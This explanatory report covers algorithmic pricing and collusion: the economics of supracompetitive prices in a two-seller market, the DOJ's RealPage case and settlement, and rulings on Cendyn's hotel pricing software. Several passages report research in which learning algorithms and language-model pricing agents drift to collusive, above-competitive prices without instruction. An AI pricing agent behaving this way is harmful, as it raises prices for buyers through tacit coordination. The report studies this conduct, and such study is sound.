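# Price Coordination Through a Shared Software Vendor and Through Independently Learning Algorithms

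## What are the two ways pricing software can raise prices?

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or recommend what a seller charges. Economists and competition authorities worry that it might raise prices above the competitive level in two ways. The first is that rival sellers give their data, and some of their decisions, to the same vendor. The second is that each seller runs its own program and prices end up high even though the programs exchange nothing. Airlines and hotels have used algorithmic pricing for decades, and online marketplaces spread it to ordinary shops. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 companies offering 185 pricing algorithms in 2021.

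The best-known example of a shared vendor is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents to landlords who compete for the same tenants. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme* (2024), alleged that landlords agreed to give RealPage nonpublic information about their rents and lease terms, and that RealPage used the pooled information to train its software and produce recommendations for each landlord. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) lists rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy projections among the data, details that a landlord could not have learned from a competitor's advertisements.

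Pricing software can also raise prices when competing firms each use a separate learning program. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) describes a market with two online firms, perhaps booksellers, that sell the same products to customers who can easily compare prices. Suppose each firm's program tries different prices, records the profit and the other firm's advertised price each time, and gradually chooses more often the prices that have earned high profits. The firms exchange no data or messages, and nobody instructs either program to cooperate. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated sellers of roughly this kind and found that their prices settled well above the competitive level.

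### A market with two sellers

That last phrase needs a benchmark, and much of the simulation literature takes its benchmark from the same small market. Calvano and colleagues used this market to study learning algorithms, and later researchers used it to study language models, so the same few numbers recur across studies.

Two sellers each offer one product, which costs 1 per unit to supply. The products are similar without being identical, and a buyer may take neither. In every round both sellers post a price at the same moment. The share of potential buyers who choose seller 1 is

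q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Economists call this logit demand. The two prices are p₁ and p₂, a is the quality of the products, and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. When μ is smaller, buyers switch more readily to save a few cents. Calvano and colleagues set a = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25. A seller's profit is its margin times its share, (p − 1) × q.

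Each exponential is a weight for how attractive one option is. If both sellers charge 1.473, each product has a weight of about 8.24, and buying nothing has a weight of 1. Each seller therefore gets 8.24 / 17.47, or 47 percent, of potential buyers and earns 0.473 × 0.471 = 0.223. The competitive price, which game theorists call the one-shot Nash price, is 1.473 because neither seller can earn more in a single round by changing its price while the other seller's price stays the same. Competing sellers can charge well above the cost of 1 because buyers have some attachment to each product. The competitive price would fall to 1 only if buyers saw the products as perfect substitutes.

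If one owner ran both shops, the price that maximises joint profit would be 1.925, the monopoly price. Each shop would sell less, to 36 percent of potential buyers, but earn more, 0.337. The share of potential buyers who buy nothing would rise from about 6 percent to 27 percent. Any price above the competitive price of 1.473 is supracompetitive, whether or not it reaches 1.925 and however the sellers arrived at it.

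The table follows from the same formula and shows why two separate owners have trouble staying at the monopoly price.

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.473 | 0.118 | 0.368 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

A seller that raises its price to the monopoly level of 1.925 alone loses almost half its profit. If both sellers charge 1.925, A's best single-round move is to cut its price to 1.66, which raises its profit by 22 percent and leaves B worse off than under competition. B has the same incentive to cut, so the sellers can't sustain the monopoly price if they compete for only one round.

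To say how far a market has moved from competition towards monopoly, Calvano and colleagues use a ratio of profits, usually called the collusion index:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is average profit per seller, πN is profit at the competitive price and πM is profit at the monopoly price. Suppose both sellers charge 1.70. Each earns 0.304, so Δ = (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.71. The price has gone only halfway from competitive to monopoly, yet the sellers already collect 71 percent of the extra profit, since profit rises steeply at first and flattens out near the top.

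Some studies apply the ratio to prices instead of profits, which matters when comparing their results. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports an average price of 1.646, a price index of 0.38. If two sellers both charged that price, their profit index would be 0.57. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) finds a price index of 0.67, which is nearly the same result as the profit index of 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues found, although 0.85 looks much worse for buyers. If both sellers charge 1.775, the price index is 0.67 and the profit index is 0.87.

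The profit index, Δ, can also be zero when prices are far above the monopoly level. At a price of 2.35, so many buyers decline to buy that each seller earns 0.223 again. For this reason, Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reports a price index alongside the profit index. Lee's market has four sellers, which changes the benchmark prices to 1.33 and 2.05.

### Why high prices can last

Real shops open again the next morning, and that changes the calculation. Suppose A believes that if it ever cuts its price, B will go back to 1.473 and stay there for good. Economists call B's plan a grim trigger strategy. By holding the monopoly price, A earns 0.337 in every round. By cutting, it earns 0.412 once and 0.223 ever after. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value A puts on a unit of profit in the next round compared with the same profit now. Holding is then worth πM / (1 − δ), and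 cutting is worth πD + δπN / (1 − δ), where πD is the 0.412 from the undercut. Holding is at least as good when

δ ≥ (πD − πM) / (πD − πN) ≈ 0.39

which agrees with the threshold of about 40 percent that Calvano and colleagues give. Their simulations use δ = 0.95, a patient seller. At that value the high price is worth 6.75 to A and the undercut 4.65.

The second requirement, after patience, is detection. If B needs two rounds to notice the cut, A earns the 0.412 twice, and the patience threshold rises to 0.63. If B needs ten rounds, it rises to 0.91. A program that checks competitors' prices every few minutes shortens the delay, and on some marketplaces this takes little effort. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon's data interface lets sellers retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query.

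The last requirement is that the punishment hurts A and that A believes B would carry it out. A might doubt this, because a price war costs B money too. A short price war followed by a return to the old price can be enough, and it keeps one mistake from ruining the market permanently. High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers, because whoever undercuts takes customers from several rivals at once. For Lee's four-seller market, the grim trigger threshold is about 0.56 instead of 0.39.

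High prices can therefore be stable. More generally, the folk theorem shows that in a game without a known end, sufficiently patient players can sustain many different outcomes, including prices above the competitive level. The theorem does not explain how sellers would reach one of those outcomes without talking. They need to arrive at roughly the same price, and each needs to expect the right consequences from a price cut. This is hard for human managers, and whether it is easier for programs is largely an empirical question.

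When sellers do manage it without talking, the result is tacit collusion, in which high prices persist because each seller expects the others to answer a price cut. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, define it by the absence of an explicit agreement. The two booksellers have an agreement if they promise each other not to go below 1.90, but not if they never speak and each stays at 1.90 only because it expects a price war otherwise. Buyers pay the same price in both cases, and the sellers face the same incentives, shown in the table above. Courts have nonetheless treated the cases very differently, because US law on price fixing targets agreements. Harrington argued that collusion by autonomous pricing programs therefore does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal ban on agreements that restrain trade. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic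 Antitrust Paradox*, contends that the usual reasons for tolerating tacit collusion do not apply to algorithms, and that existing law can reach it.

High prices alone do not prove tacit collusion. Sellers might charge too much because their programs have not learned that a lower price would earn more profit, in which case no threat of punishment is keeping prices high. Calvano and colleagues stress this distinction and believe they found real punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reran the experiment and doubt that the punishment deters much. Bichler and colleagues use "collusion" for any persistent supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. The dispute matters for remedies because an authority can break up a system of threats only if one exists.

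### Data, decision rules and the market

The landlords and the booksellers differ in several respects at once, so comparing them is a poor way to find out what drives prices up. It helps to ask separately what the rivals have in common.

Competing sellers that use pricing software may share confidential data, so that one landlord's recommended rent depends on a competitor's private leases. They may share a decision rule, the formula or model that turns information into a price. Two shops with the same rule will tend to respond to the same event in the same way, even if neither has the other's private data. Or sellers may share only the market they watch, including its advertised prices and customers.

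In the RealPage case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged separate wrongs involving data and decision rules. It claimed that landlords agreed to share and use competitively sensitive information, and also that they aligned their pricing strategies and responses by adopting software designed for that purpose. The settlement terms largely bar RealPage from using competitors' nonpublic data in a recommendation, but still allow it to sell the same pricing system to competing landlords. Those landlords can therefore use a common decision rule without common current data.

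Four arrangements matter for the evidence on pricing software, and they sit at different points on this scale.

| Arrangement | Confidential data | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vendor (the RealPage allegation) | Pooled | One vendor's system |
| Self-play simulation | Separate | One learning method, run separately by each seller |
| Same-provider market | Separate | One developer's trained model |
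| Cross-provider market | Separate | Models from different developers |

In self-play, every competitor runs the same algorithm, but each learns its own pricing rule. Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each price in each situation and corrects it by trial and error. Their two sellers started with identical tables and settings, but the tables soon diverged because each seller experimented at random. Both sellers ended up charging the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions.

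In a same-provider market, rival sellers' agents run on one developer's AI model. In Garra's (2026) *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, two sellers delegated their pricing to the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Both agents therefore started with whatever the model had learned about pricing and price wars, and could differ only through their instructions, the history each one saw, and chance. But nobody pooled the sellers' private results, so in that respect the experiment is much less like RealPage than the phrase "same provider" suggests.

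In a cross-provider market, the agents run on models from different developers. Lee gives the example of a hardware store whose pricing assistant is built on a Google model and a competitor across the street whose assistant is built on an OpenAI model. These agents come closest to having only the market in common, though their models may have been trained on much of the same public text.

In computer science, as Calvano and colleagues explain, independent learning means that each program updates its own estimates and treats its rivals' actions as part of the environment. Programs can be independent in this sense even if they have the same designer. In their baseline market, both sellers have the same algorithm, learning rate, schedule of experiments and degree of patience, though a supplement covers some asymmetric cases. They acknowledged that tacit collusion is a coordination problem that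 programs of the same class might solve more easily. Six years later, Lee described the research on learning algorithms as almost exclusively about markets in which every firm runs the same algorithm. Garra's agents each had their own prompt and notes, but one model produced both sets of prices.

The distinction may matter, because Bichler and colleagues observed sustained high prices only where all sellers used the same version of certain algorithms. Common training can matter as well as common design, since two programs that learned against each other may have adapted to each other's behavior. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) guards against both by pairing pricing policies at random and redrawing whenever the two are identical or were trained as a pair.

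## What did RealPage's software do, and what has the case settled?

RealPage sold landlords three programs for setting rents. YieldStar was its older main product, and AI Revenue Management (AIRM) was a successor that shared much of the same code. RealPage gained the third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), through an acquisition in 2017. *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), a Federal Register notice that reprints the Department of Justice's amended complaint of January 2025, describes in detail how the programs worked. The department opened the case in August 2024, and the complaint quotes internal documents and testimony from landlords' staff. However, it presents only the plaintiffs' side. RealPage denies wrongdoing, and the two sides never went to trial.

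### What landlords supplied

Landlords that used YieldStar or AIRM let RealPage collect their leasing records every night. The records included the rent each tenant paid after discounts, the length of the lease, the features of the apartment, and how many people had visited the building or applied to live there. These two programs covered about 3 million apartments. The pricing software could also use records from landlords that used RealPage's other products, for managing properties or comparing a building's performance with the market, because their contracts allowed it. That gave RealPage data on more than 16 million apartments, including many whose landlords set rents by hand. RealPage also made over 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords about occupancy, rents and discounts.

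Some of this information was public, since landlords advertise their asking rents. But renewal offers go only to the sitting tenant, so a landlord without RealPage's data had little idea what its competitors' tenants were agreeing to pay when they renewed. The software used individual leases in its calculation without showing them to other landlords. It displayed a summary chart of the lowest and highest rents for comparable apartments.

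LRO relied mainly on competitors' prices that its users entered each week, some taken from websites and some obtained from the competitors directly. In a 2018 training document, RealPage told LRO clients that it couldn't update competitors' rents for them because that "could be considered price collusion." The Department of Justice argued that AIRM and YieldStar did what RealPage had said it couldn't do for LRO clients.

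### From pooled leases to a daily rent

AIRM's calculation began with statistical models that RealPage trained on millions of signed leases, applications and visitor records, and retrained three or four times a year. The U.S. Department of Justice later described three models. One predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply, and the other two predict whether a current tenant will renew, before and after the landlord has approved a renewal offer. Training produces coefficients, numbers that measure, for instance, how much a higher renewal offer reduces the chance that a tenant stays. RealPage applied the same coefficients to AIRM clients across the country, though the renewal models may have differed for landlords that kept their records in software from Yardi, a competitor.

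Every night the software then recommended a rent for each floor plan, a group of similar apartments such as a building's one-bedrooms. It identified nearby buildings with similar layouts and rents, and used their signed leases to find the bottom and top of the local rent range. It also forecast how many leases the building should be signing, and recommended a change in rent if leasing ran ahead of or behind that forecast. To decide how much to change the rent, it estimated how many leases the landlord would gain or lose at each price (a demand curve), partly from competitors' leases. RealPage told one client in training that this could turn a $10 increase into a $50 one.

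The software could recommend a higher rent because competitors' rents had moved, even when a building's leasing was exactly on forecast. In a hypothetical example, a building charges $1,600 for a one-bedroom while comparable apartments nearby rent for $1,500 to $2,000, which puts it a fifth of the way up the range. If new leases elsewhere shift the range to between $1,600 and $2,100, the building would have to charge $1,700 to stay a fifth of the way up, so the software would recommend an increase.

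Any competent rental manager follows the market to some extent. The department objected to using confidential leases to do so, and to the feedback that arises when neighboring buildings use the same program. The building's new leases at $1,700 enter the data behind the neighbors' recommendations, and the neighbors' increases then affect the building's own recommendations. A RealPage executive testified that in 2020 he saw "eerily similar" trends among neighboring buildings that used YieldStar. This is some evidence of the software's influence, but neighboring buildings also face the same local demand, and in 2020 they faced the same pandemic.

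Using data from other buildings could also lead competitors to similar prices. If a building had too little leasing history, RealPage used records from a comparable building, which it called a surrogate. Two competitors with overlapping surrogates would get similar demand curves and therefore similar price recommendations. One of the country's largest landlords used surrogates at more than 80 percent of its properties.

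Once the property manager entered a rent for the floor plan, the software turned it into a price for each apartment, move-in date and lease length. It set higher prices for leases that would end when many apartments were likely to be vacant. If the landlord had turned on a setting called market seasonality, this adjustment also took into account competitors' expected vacancies. The adjustment could only raise a price, and it applied even if the manager had rejected the recommended rent.

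### Limits on price cuts

RealPage added rules, which it called guardrails, that overrode the software's ordinary calculation. The simplest was a hard floor, which kept the software from recommending a rent below the bottom of the local range, though it could recommend one above the top. In the simulations' two-seller market, when both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925, either one gains by cutting its price to 1.66. A program that treats the other seller's price as a floor would never recommend that cut. If every landlord in a neighborhood followed such recommendations, the bottom of the range could rise but could hardly fall.

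Another rule, revenue protection, dealt with weak demand. Suppose a landlord wants to fill ten apartments, but the model predicts that only seven will lease, even at the lowest rent the software will recommend. Revenue protection lowered the target to seven and looked for the rent that would earn the most from seven leases. Landlords could not turn it off. In June 2023 one landlord complained that "something in your model is broken" because rents were not falling much in a building with many vacancies. Leasing fewer apartments for more money can suit a landlord acting alone, so the rule is not collusive in itself. The department objected that competitors' data determined both the prediction and the minimum rent.

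The governor is harder to explain as ordinary profit-seeking. The software recommended the day's calculated best rent if it would bring in more revenue than the previous day's, but if it would bring in less, the software recommended the recent average, even though its own calculation favored a different rent. If the rule was meant to smooth out daily noise, it should have smoothed increases as well.

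Until 2022, when a floor plan had reached its target occupancy, the software recommended 95 percent of the highest rent the floor plan had recently achieved. RealPage then changed the software to recommend the highest rent among competitors, even if the building had been charging far less.

### How RealPage encouraged landlords to follow the recommendations

Each morning a property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. The manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to write a separate business reason for each one they didn't accept. A pricing adviser, usually a RealPage employee, reviewed the reasons and took any disagreement to the manager's superior. The Department of Justice counted at least 683 zip codes where the same adviser was responsible for buildings run by different landlords.

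Auto-accept removed even this step. By default, it accepted any change of up to 3 percent in a day and 8 percent in a week. Landlords could adjust those limits or turn the feature off. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to turn it on with the limits at zero, so that it accepted nothing, and to argue for wider limits later.

RealPage also held monthly meetings for its users, many of whom competed with each other. In May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords spent about fifteen minutes in a group chat telling each other how they were raising renewal rents and cutting back on discounts. A representative of Willow Bridge, one of the landlords the department later sued, asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" After press coverage in late 2022, RealPage began using a notice at these meetings to tell participants not to discuss prices or pricing strategies.

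Landlords' staff also dealt with each other directly. The January 2025 amendment added allegations about these exchanges, including that landlords told competitors whether they used auto-accept (Holland & Knight, 2025). In September 2020, executives at Camden and LivCor compared their renewal increases, and Camden then raised its own cap to match LivCor's gains. Such conduct is a familiar antitrust concern even without software. It strengthens the case against the landlords, but it also makes RealPage a poor test of the effect of shared software alone, because the same firms were sharing data, using a common program and talking to each other.

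RealPage's figures leave some doubt about how closely landlords followed the software. They show that between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords set rents for new leases within 1 percent of the recommendation only 40 to 50 percent of the time. The department replied that more than 85 percent of final rents were within 5 percent of the recommendation. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIRM sometimes capped a day's recommended increase at 5 percent, so a manager who ignored it and kept yesterday's rent could still have been within that range. The adjustments for lease length are better evidence of influence, because they used competitors' data whether or not the manager accepted the recommended rent.

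### The three claims and RealPage's answers

The department made two claims under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The first was that RealPage and the landlords unlawfully agreed to share and use confidential information. A revenue management director at Greystar, one of the largest landlords, testified that she understood that competing users had agreed with RealPage to pool their data for the software.

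The U.S. Department of Justice's second claim was that the landlords agreed to use the software to align their pricing. Each landlord had its own contract with RealPage, and the department argued that by using the software as RealPage designed it, competitors aligned how they set rents, priced amenities and managed occupancy. It did not allege that they had promised to accept every recommendation. As part of this argument, the department contended in the amended complaint that the shared coefficients in the software's decision rule made landlords react to events in more standard and predictable ways than they would have separately. But RealPage had computed those coefficients from pooled data, so the case never isolated the effect of a common rule from the effect of pooling data.

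The third claim, under Section 2, was that RealPage had monopolised the market for commercial rent-setting software, or tried to. The company estimated that it had at least 80 percent of that market. The department argued that more landlords brought more confidential data, which attracted more landlords, and that another vendor could not compete unless it collected confidential data in the same way. The direct victims under this claim are other software companies.

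RealPage has publicly disputed that its software raised rents or replaced landlords' judgment. The company insists that its data historically pushed rents down, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025), and its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, said that it helps operators make "informed, independent decisions." The acceptance figures give some support to the claim that landlords used their own judgment. RealPage also asked the court to dismiss the case, which the Department of Justice opposed in filings listed on its *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* page. The department had dropped a separate criminal investigation in December 2024, as RISMedia reported in *DOJ Amends Complaint in RealPage Lawsuit, Reveals Cooperating Defendant* (2025).

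### The settlement of November 2025

The Department of Justice and RealPage proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage admitted nothing and, as Real Estate News noted in *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), paid no financial penalty. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets separate rules for running the software and for training the models behind it.

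When the software runs, RealPage may not use nonpublic data that it holds on buildings with other owners. It may still use asking rents, advertised discounts and other public information, which includes whatever a landlord tells someone who reasonably presents as a prospective renter. The ban has two exceptions:

- A building with less than two years of its own history may borrow another owner's data if its own owner has no comparable building. The data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not lend the same data to competing owners in one area.
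- RealPage may make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024. The department allowed this to avoid disrupting parts of the software that it considered harmless.

RealPage may still train its models on competitors' nonpublic data, but the data must be at least 12 months old and may not come from leases still in force. It may use actual rents to train only the model that predicts renewals after the landlord has approved an offer. Its three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and any new model that uses competitors' nonpublic data may not distinguish between places within the country. The department reasoned that a statewide estimate should be of little use for coordinating rents in one city, because states tend to be larger than the largest local rental market in its complaint.

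A landlord in Charlotte should therefore no longer receive a recommended rent that RealPage's software computed from the lease a neighboring landlord signed last week. The software may still use a coefficient based on expired leases from across North Carolina, including the neighbor's, and may use the same one for both landlords.

The judgment also changes the features that the department had criticised.

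| Feature | Rule in the judgment |
|---|---|
| Hard floor | Landlords can let recommendations go as far below the range as they go above it |
| Revenue protection | RealPage may not reduce the target number of leases, except to round it |
| Full-occupancy rule | The software may use only the building's own information |
| Governor | Limits on increases and decreases must match, and the landlord sets them |
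| Auto-accept | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Rejected recommendations | RealPage may not impede rejection or reward acceptance |

RealPage may not survey landlords for nonpublic data to use in recommending rents, and its advisers may not pass such data from one client to another. RealPage may still hold user meetings, but not to discuss pricing strategies or market trends based on nonpublic data. A monitor selected by the department will check compliance for three years, with a possible 18-month extension. The department may inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

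### Disagreement over the terms

The American Antitrust Institute, which favors stronger antitrust enforcement, asked in its public comments to the court how the settlement would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules (*AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage*, 2026). The question was fair, because the settlement removes most of the current data that competitors shared and makes several rules less one-sided, but still lets competing landlords use the same models. If standardised reactions were part of the harm, as the Justice Department had alleged, some of that harm could remain.

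The institute also asked how much competitor data landlords could enter themselves. The U.S. Department of Justice had said that recommendations would rest only on a landlord's own data and public data. The judgment's wording is looser, because its ban on using competitors' data at run time exempts information that users type in, and its ban on sharing such information covers only what another owner entered. Under that wording, a landlord could phone a competitor, enter the rents it learned and receive a recommendation that takes them into account. The phone call might itself break antitrust law, but some LRO users were already working this way.

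Perlman (2026) reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the government told the court the settlement fully resolved the problem.

National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* quotes RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman as saying that, through the decree, the department was willing to "bless the legality" of the company's past and planned product changes. That overstates what RealPage obtained. RealPage has good reason to think that the department will not sue over software that follows the settlement's terms. But the department can ask for further relief within five years if it concludes that the judgment has failed to fix the violations it alleged, and the settlement does not bind private plaintiffs.

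### Where the cases stand

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The judge did not have to decide whether RealPage had broken the law, because the Tunney Act, which governs such approvals, requires a judge to determine only whether a settlement is in the public interest. Courts give the government broad discretion on that question.

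Most of the landlords the department sued have been settling too. Cortland agreed to terms in January 2025. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments, settled in August 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) in its case is dated 2 March. Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. LivCor settled with the department in December 2025 and with nine states for $7 million, and the judge approved the states' deal in June 2026, as MLex reported in *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice filed its explanation of a proposed judgment against Willow Bridge in July. PRIA's *Feds Bust Rental Giants for Secret Price-Fixing Scheme*, an automated digest of federal notices, also lists a proposed judgment against Pinnacle.

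Renters brought their own cases against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023, and these were brought together in a federal court in Tennessee. Citing a filing of 15 October 2026, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court had approved the settlements.

The settlement fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. It covers people who paid rent between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 in buildings licensed for RealPage's pricing software. In 2023 a RealPage sales representative put the number of apartments on that software at about 4.8 million, so the fund is about $75 per apartment for seven years of rent, before any fees. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and both sides settled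 to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so this figure is not an estimate of the overcharge.

The Tennessee litigation may not be quite over. In October 2026 the judge refused to let state attorneys general join settlement negotiations but said he would consider their objections to the terms, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*.

Every payment and restriction so far has come from a settlement. After four years of litigation, no court has decided whether RealPage and its clients made an unlawful agreement, or whether the software raised anyone's rent. Courts also haven't ruled on the monopoly claim or on whether the redesigned software is lawful.

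The remaining government suits could still produce a ruling. North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's case continued after the federal settlement. RealPage has argued that the settlement leaves the states nothing to litigate, and in September 2026 a group of states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Kentucky filed its own case in July 2025 and settled with Greystar a year later, Law360 reported in *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*.

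The District of Columbia is suing RealPage and several landlords in its local court. In September 2026, it agreed to settle with two of the landlords for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. A jury was due to hear the rest of the case on 29 March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

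## When does the law treat shared pricing software as a conspiracy?

RealPage and most of its clients settled before any court decided whether they had conspired. The law on shared pricing software therefore comes largely from other lawsuits, in which guests sued hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City and renters sued landlords that used Yardi's software. Judges ruled differently in these cases, mostly because the plaintiffs alleged different facts.

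### Agreements, parallel prices and the rim of the wheel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court has long read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that there was an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. The agreement can be unwritten and even unspoken. In the Atlantic City case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described an agreement in the usual terms, such as a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme."

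Conspirators rarely leave a written record, so courts let plaintiffs use circumstantial evidence. Similar prices alone are not enough. If two petrol stations on the same corner both raise their prices on Friday, they may have conspired, but the wholesale price may also have gone up, or one owner may have seen the other's new price and matched it. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors": a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two factors often prove little, because every seller would like prices to be high, and a seller that expects its rivals to match a price cut has its own reason not to make one.

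A shared vendor complicates the question of conspiracy because the competitors may never deal with each other. Lawyers picture the arrangement as a wheel, with the vendor as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. Ten landlords who each have a contract with RealPage have conspired with each other only if the wheel also has a rim, meaning an agreement that connects the landlords.

Competitors in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy can form the rim, an agreement among themselves, without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a manager at a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely went along, and the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among them because each had joined the plan knowing that the others had received the same invitation.

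The rim also affects how hard the case is to win, because an agreement among competitors to fix prices is illegal per se. The court doesn't ask whether prices rose or whether the agreement had benefits. Courts judge most other restraints under the rule of reason, where plaintiffs must prove harm to competition in a defined market and defendants may answer that the arrangement also helped competition. This can take years of expert evidence.

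Most rulings on pricing software so far have come on motions to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a violation plausible. The rulings are therefore useful for learning which facts matter, but they are weak evidence of what the software did.

### The same vendor in Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Cendyn sells room-pricing software to hotels. Hotels continuously feed their own prices and occupancy into its main program, GuestRev, which recommends room prices at least once a day. A companion tool, RevCaster, collects competitors' advertised prices.

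Guests sued the software vendor Cendyn, along with Caesars, Wynn and other companies with hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. They first claimed a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. They did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data in another hotel's recommendations. The hotels could also reject a recommendation, though only staff with override permissions could do so, and Cendyn advertised that users accepted 90 percent of them. The trial judge found no facts that suggested an agreement among the hotels. On appeal, the guests abandoned the conspiracy claim and kept only their claim that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised prices.

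The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this claim in August 2025. Judge Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, reasoned that a license obliges the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software, but leaves the hotel free to set its own room prices. He compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, and to a research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for late checkout, but each would still have as much reason as before to undercut the others. A hotel could lawfully choose Cendyn because it knew that its competitors used it, as long as there was no agreement among the hotels.

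The comparison with market research fits a vendor that sells facts about customers better than one that recommends prices. Knowing that guests sleep late doesn't tell a hotel how to respond when its neighbor cuts a price, but pricing software can. If each hotel expects the others' software to match a price cut, the vendor has weakened their incentive to compete, even if it pools none of their data. But the guests who sued had to allege facts showing that Cendyn's software did this, and the court found none in their complaint.

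Bea also left questions open in footnotes. The analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information. Hotels that agreed with each other to follow voluntary recommendations could still be liable for price fixing. The court did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a vendor binding control of its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

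Guests of Atlantic City's casino-hotels sued over the same vendor's software and made the allegation missing from the Las Vegas case. They alleged that Cendyn processed each hotel's current, nonpublic prices and occupancy together with those of its competitors, and that each hotel knew this. They also claimed that Cendyn had told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, they would have access to one another's data through a shared algorithm and their prices would rise significantly. If that is true, Cendyn's sales pitch worked much like the cinema manager's letter.

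The trial judge dismissed the case in 2024 because the wheel had no rim. The hotels had signed up over fourteen years, they kept the final say over prices, and the judge saw no adequate allegation of pooling. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed on each point:

- **Timing.** The guests alleged that the hotels conspired by continuing to rely on the software from mid-2018, so it mattered little when each had signed up.
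- **Final say.** Competitors fix prices when they agree on them, even if they sometimes depart from them later. According to the guests, the hotels accepted 90 percent of recommendations, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it overrode one.
- **Pooling.** The guests had alleged it plainly enough. The court would not require them to explain how proprietary software worked before they had a chance to examine it.

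The court also relied on the guests' allegation that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent, which implies higher room prices. Casino-hotels earn most of their money from gambling, so an empty room also means lost gambling revenue, and one would expect a hotel with empty rooms to cut its prices. The judges wrote that, apart from collusion, "we can think of no other explanation" for hotels not doing so.

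The price figures make the Las Vegas guests' story plausible, which is all the guests needed at this stage, but could not prove it. The guests complained that hotels had shifted from filling rooms to raising profit, and Bea answered that economists assume every firm tries to maximise profit. A hotel might have learned from better software that it had been selling rooms too cheaply. One defendant, Hard Rock, also did not fit the pattern, because after it opened in 2018 its occupancy mostly rose and its prices showed no clear trend.

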